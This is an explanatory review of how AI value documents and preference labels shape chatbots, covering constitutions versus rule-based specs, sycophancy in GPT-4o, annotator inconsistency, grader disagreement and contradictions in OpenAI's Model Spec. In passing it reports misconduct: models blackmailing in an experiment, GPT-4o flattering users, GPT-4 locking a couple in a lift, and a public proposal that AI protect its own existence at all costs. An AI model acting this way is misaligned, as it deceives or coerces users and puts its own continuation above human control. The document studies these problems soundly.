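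Kutasov and colleagues had better results. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment on a smaller class of model, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that later training targeted harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The failures occurred when later training was unrelated to the documents. In the successful tests on Qwen, the model also trained on demonstrations of the same principles after the documents. Developers who rely on documents should therefore expect to reinforce them, and should test the model again after each later stage of training.

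### The case for firm rules and the case for judgment

The two companies also disagree about how much a written document should leave to the model's judgment. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Claude's Constitution* that clear rules have several advantages. People can see in advance what a model should do and recognise violations more easily. Rules also don't depend on the model's good sense, and they make it harder for users to talk the model into bad behaviour. But nobody can foresee every situation, so a model that follows a rule rigidly may defeat the rule's purpose.

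Anthropic's constitution generally favours judgment and explains its rules. It keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences, where judgment may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Askell and colleagues also worry that a narrow rule can teach a broader lesson. If a chatbot must always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help the user, it may learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people. That could then affect its conversations about other subjects.

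OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for explicit rules. Greater intelligence helps a model solve a mathematical problem, but it cannot settle which values should prevail when people disagree. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, the public would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would decide everything else. A chatbot also rarely knows a user's full situation. In such cases, specific guidance makes its behaviour more consistent, even if it could have worked out a good answer itself.

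OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) resolves conflicts by ranking instructions from the company, developers and users in a chain of command. Some rules are fixed, such as those against helping to build a bomb, but most are defaults that developers or users can change. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the chatbot to make fun of him. The chatbot is supposed to use the company's own goals, such as preventing serious harm, to help resolve ambiguities, but not to pursue them independently.

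The two approaches differ less in practice than this contrast suggests. Anthropic has some absolute prohibitions, and OpenAI accepts that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters, such as how well a model expresses uncertainty or avoids unpleasant surprises. Anthropic writes its document mainly for Claude, so the explanations are part of the training material, while OpenAI writes mainly for people, who need to know whether a particular behaviour is a mistake or deliberate.

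The experiments give each side some support. Mu and colleagues show that precise rules work well when a grader can check them one by one. Li and colleagues find that giving reasons for rules reduces their misuse, as Anthropic's approach predicts, but that adding detailed rules also helps. Neither study tests the argument about public debate, which would still be a reason to prefer a written rule even if an unwritten judgment produced slightly better answers.

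## Audits of bias in preference labels and in written rules

Anyone can read a published rule, but that helps only if readers can find its flaws. Researchers have audited public sets of preference labels and published rules for inconsistent judgments and systematic errors.

### A preference for agreeable answers

The best-documented bias in preference labels is favouring answers that agree with the user, which strong optimisation can amplify. Sharma and colleagues reported early evidence of this bias in 2023. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary of that work, several commercial chatbots were sycophantic, and in existing preference data people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred such an answer to a correct one. Annotators had labelled the existing data for ordinary training, so the bias did not result from a test designed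 to provoke it.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

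The update had passed OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The trial and the new reward both measured whether users liked the answers, so the trial could miss a bias in users' preferences that the reward had reinforced. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged flattery, but nobody had written a release test for it.

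### People who contradict their own ratings

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether annotators always have a preference about what they rate. They used two public data sets in which the same person had rated similar or identical material on a scale of 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, when the same person rated near-identical exchanges, the ratings differed by at least 15 points 20 per cent of the time. One annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help.

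In the other data set, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 per cent. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and another wording of the same request 0.

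Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases of contradictory ratings of identical replies by their probable cause. They attributed 57 per cent to people who had no real opinion and answered because the task required it. Another 32 per cent seemed to reflect opinions formed on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers inferred these causes from the material, without asking the annotators. They selected the 44 cases because they were contradictory, so the percentages don't show how often labels in general lack a real opinion.

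In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful than the other half, so these contradictions were not purely random and collecting more labels would not average them out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. The paper's summary presents the 13 points as the effect of removing annotators, but the figure is the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by about half that amount.

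It is also unclear which group was right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so strict annotators may look consistent because they are strict. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether removing inconsistent people produces a better reward model. They found that people's backgrounds and attitudes explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not easily screen for it when hiring.

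Older evidence suggests some labels are poor. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) reviews part of Anthropic's public preference data and identifies six sources of unreliability. In one comparison, a user asked for other activities to try, and the annotator preferred an answer that repeated an earlier suggestion of board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

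### A proposed bias that nobody has measured

The idea that stressful work biases labels is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways it could happen. Workers might move from labelling disturbing material to ranking chatbot answers for the same employer, or the ranking itself might expose them to distressing conversations. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and much less comes from people who rank answers.

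Public data can hardly settle whether strain biases annotators' labels. Preference data sets often record the time of each label, but they seldom identify annotators reliably and usually contain nothing about breaks, workload or earlier tasks. An employer could test the idea by giving annotators the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift. If strain has the proposed effect, many people's answers would shift in the same direction, rather than in both directions as they would from random inconsistency.

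### How annotators rank competing principles

Careful annotators can also disagree because they prioritize different principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One annotator might prefer the most accurate answer, another the one that sends the user to a doctor, and another the most reassuring. The label records which answer an annotator preferred but not why.

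Buyl and colleagues examined two public sets of safety labels and found that annotators had wide latitude and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on such labels could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but chatbots trained against those reward models did not necessarily do so. An audit of the labels alone can therefore misrepresent the finished chatbot's priorities.

### One rule, several readings

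Written principles are supposed to narrow this latitude, but someone still has to interpret them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After being told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

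To measure how much models differ in applying written rules, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five open models judge whether replies in 1,000 real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85 per cent.

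These figures look worse than the disagreement between any two models would, because a single dissent among the five models splits the panel. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict 13 per cent of the time, the panel would split in half of all cases.

Some of the disagreement between models arises because a single model doesn't always give the same judgment. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* reports that when two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on the better answer 73 per cent of the time. A single model agreed with itself only 81 per cent of the time, so different readings by different models may account for only about 8 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement.

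Rewording a rule can greatly reduce disagreement over how to apply it. He et al. had one model apply each of five rules under 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law, and measured disagreement on a scale where zero means that every method gives the same verdict. A rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture scored 0.27, but the score fell to 0.03 when the rule was reworded to say that replies must not "promote or condone" torture.

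A cake recipe, for example, does nothing to oppose torture, so graders can disagree about whether it meets the original rule. It plainly meets the new one. The new rule also requires less, since a chatbot no longer has to object when a user praises torture, but most of the seven people who reviewed the rewording saw no substantial change in meaning. Consistency between graders is therefore a poor test of whether a revision preserves what the rule's writers wanted.

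### How surrounding rules change a verdict

A grader's verdicts on a rule can also change when other rules are shown with it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six graders on 500 conversations, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each grader applied every rule alone and then applied the whole list together. Verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the grader, and graders were almost always more lenient when given the whole list.

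In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old. The chatbot said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled this reply a violation of a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all the rules.

The overall verdict on a conversation conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of cases when there were two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent when there were 57. Part of this increase could be arithmetic, because a conversation fails the separate checks if it fails any one of them. A grader that wrongly flagged each rule 1 per cent of the time would flag 44 per cent of faultless conversations under 57 rules. The stricter verdicts are not necessarily right, especially for rules such as "Be creative". But all six graders were also more lenient about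 a rule against pursuing goals that nobody had given the chatbot, where leniency could be dangerous.

Constitutional AI, for example, shows the grader one randomly chosen principle at a time. If developers then test the finished chatbot against the whole constitution, they may apply a more lenient standard than they used in training, even though the wording is the same.

Liao and colleagues tried several remedies. Making graders go through the rules one by one reduced conflicts for three graders and increased them for two. Further training cut one grader's conflict rate from 71 to 38 per cent. Revised lists that stated which rules took priority removed the conflict in about a fifth of the test conversations and created a conflict in 4 per cent.

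### Contradictions in a published rulebook

Sometimes the rules themselves are at fault. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values and collected answers from 12 models. Three of the 12 then checked samples of the answers from OpenAI's five models against the Model Spec. One of these graders, o3, was also one of the five models being graded. All five broke the rules in 0.7 per cent of cases where they gave similar answers, compared with 9.7 per cent where their answers differed most.

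Zhang and colleagues reason that if very different answers all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, a user may request information that has both a dangerous use and a legitimate research use. Refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions, and helping breaks the safety rules.

This evidence is indirect, because models can also fail through poor training. It also depends on the three graders, which flagged 48, 36 and 37 per cent of the same 5,000 answers. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked a chatbot for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the chatbot's curriculum because everything in it was accurate, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because of what it left out. People could easily disagree about this case too.

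Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, avoided the problem of poorly trained models by auditing the text of the Model Spec. They divided the August 2026 version into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority. They then used a language model to search for pairs of rules that no single answer could satisfy. For each pair, the model had to describe a concrete situation and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. The model reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

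Two rules in the Model Spec conflict when a developer wants only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for a program to process. One requires the chatbot to translate such text without comment, and the other requires it to point out a false premise. A second possible conflict arises when a mother describes putting her child at risk and then asks for reassurance that she is a good mother. One rule allows polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. Whether these two rules conflict is debatable, since the first only permits reassurance and a chatbot that withholds it breaks neither.

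The search cost about $56 in language model fees, or $11 for each confirmed contradiction, not counting the reviewers' time. When Xie and colleagues gave a model the whole document and asked for contradictions, reviewers confirmed none of those it reported. The five confirmed contradictions are probably a minimum, because the search did not compare rules of different authority. Nobody knows how often users run into situations where the rules conflict.

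### A constitution written by the public

Contradictions are even harder to avoid when many people write the rules. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. According to He and colleagues, participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The organisers kept statements that won enough support within the different opinion groups, then reworded them into the format Constitutional AI requires.

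Researchers trained one model on a constitution drawn from the views of 1,000 members of the public and another on Anthropic's own. In the published comparison, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias across nine categories, such as age and religion, and the two models performed similarly in language, mathematics and helpfulness. The experiment shows that changing who writes the principles can change a model's biases. Because both models learned from written principles, it doesn't show whether the same 1,000 people would have had more or less influence by labelling answers.

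He and his colleagues criticise the process itself. Participants proposed that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, but also that developers should not train it on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Another proposal was that AI must protect its own existence at all costs. The organisers filtered out many such statements but had no independent procedure for telling a bad-faith proposal from an unpopular minority view. Some of the remaining principles, such as choosing the "most acceptable" response, were so vague that the grader had to supply most of the meaning.

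### Are people noisy and AI graders biased?

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* repeats a common rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and that the reverse is true of AI labels. According to the textbook, a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

If the rule of thumb were true, a modest number of human labels would be worth the money. Suppose people rate harm with a shared bias of 5 points and an individual scatter of 30, while an AI grader has a bias of 10. Even an unlimited number of AI labels would leave an error of 10 points. By the earlier formula for averaging judgments, 12 human labels match that typical error and 13 reduce it further. But if people's shared bias is also 10 points, no number of human labels brings the error below 10.

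The audits support only the claim that human labels are noisy. People also share some strong biases, such as one towards agreement. AI graders are less consistent than the rule of thumb suggests, since a model that agrees with itself only 81 per cent of the time is noisy, although it can be queried repeatedly and cheaply. AI graders are also biased, and Liao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that they favour long answers, answers in a certain position and answers they wrote themselves. These biases vary, however. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in length between the answers that people or AI preferred and those they rejected.

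Human labels have a good reputation partly because of how bias is defined. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) counts an AI grader as biased whenever its preferences differ from people's. This definition is reasonable for correcting cheap labels with expensive ones, but it assumes that human labels are unbiased. A grader that prefers the truth would therefore count as biased if people prefer flattery.

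A particular danger of AI graders is that one model may produce every label. Its mistakes then cannot cancel out, whereas a varied group of people may make different mistakes.

### What counts as bias

Whether a label is biased depends on what developers wanted it for. According to Coyne, annotators may extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence, or exercise some authority of their own, and each role calls for different people and different checks.

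| Role of the labels | What would count as bias | Whom to choose | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' view | Departing from what the designers would decide | People who judge as the designers would | Compare labels with the designers' own |
| Evidence about facts | Departing from the truth | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between annotators, or cases with known answers |
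| Evidence about a community's views | Misrepresenting the community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Compare the spread of labels with the spread of opinion |
| Authority | An unrepresentative panel or an unfair vote | A random or representative sample | Examine how people were chosen and how votes were combined |

Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Their labels are biased if they are treated as evidence about the facts. They are also biased as an extension of the designers' view if the company wants its chatbot to correct people. But they may be accurate as evidence about what the public likes. If the annotators are a representative panel with authority to decide, their preference is a reason to let the chatbot agree, though Coyne adds that such authority can be limited.

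Whether an annotator needs an opinion of her own also depends on her role. To apply a company's policy, she only needs to understand the policy well. But if she is supposed to represent the public, a score she made up just to finish the task doesn't reflect anyone's views.

Developers go wrong when they choose annotators for one purpose and use their labels for another. Safe RLHF used annotators whose answers matched the researchers' own. Their labels are suitable for extending the researchers' view, but would be unsuitable as a record of what the public considers harmful. Coyne recommends giving each question to people suited to it. For example, experts might judge whether an answer is true, while a representative sample judges whether it is offensive.

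The same distinction applies to written rules. A company cannot misrepresent its own views by writing them into a constitution, even if outsiders dislike them. But if it presents the constitution as the public's, the way it filters and rewords the public's proposals could bias the result.

### Finding and repairing a fault

Outsiders can quickly find some faults in a published rule. Xie and colleagues needed only the text, $56 and careful reading to find the five contradictions they reported to OpenAI, which then began discussing them internally. Auditing labels requires the underlying data, and preferably repeated judgments by the same people. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used data sets seldom have the same person rate the same output twice.

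Recovering principles from preference labels is of limited help in auditing the labels for bias. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, the recovered principles predicted about 65 per cent of new choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Different methods also produced different lists of principles that predicted the labels equally well, so an auditor who finds a prejudiced principle on one list cannot be sure that the annotators had it in mind.

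An outsider can't learn from reading a rule how a grader applies it in training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests drawing on cases that people have already decided, much as courts use precedents, which would give graders and critics something more definite to work with. Outsiders also don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model. Xie and colleagues showed that the document contradicts itself but could not show that the contradiction had affected any chatbot.

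A written rule is usually easy to repair. One sentence exempting text that a program will process would fix the Canberra case. To repair biased labels, developers have to work out which ones are affected and collect them again. At a dollar each, 20,000 new labels would cost $20,000, and the new annotators might share the old ones' bias. After either repair, developers must retrain the chatbot and check that its behaviour has changed as intended.

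Outsiders can also notice a fault without seeing any labels or rules. Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery within days by talking to it. Only OpenAI could connect the flattery to its use of user ratings, and its quickest fix was to restore the previous version of the model.
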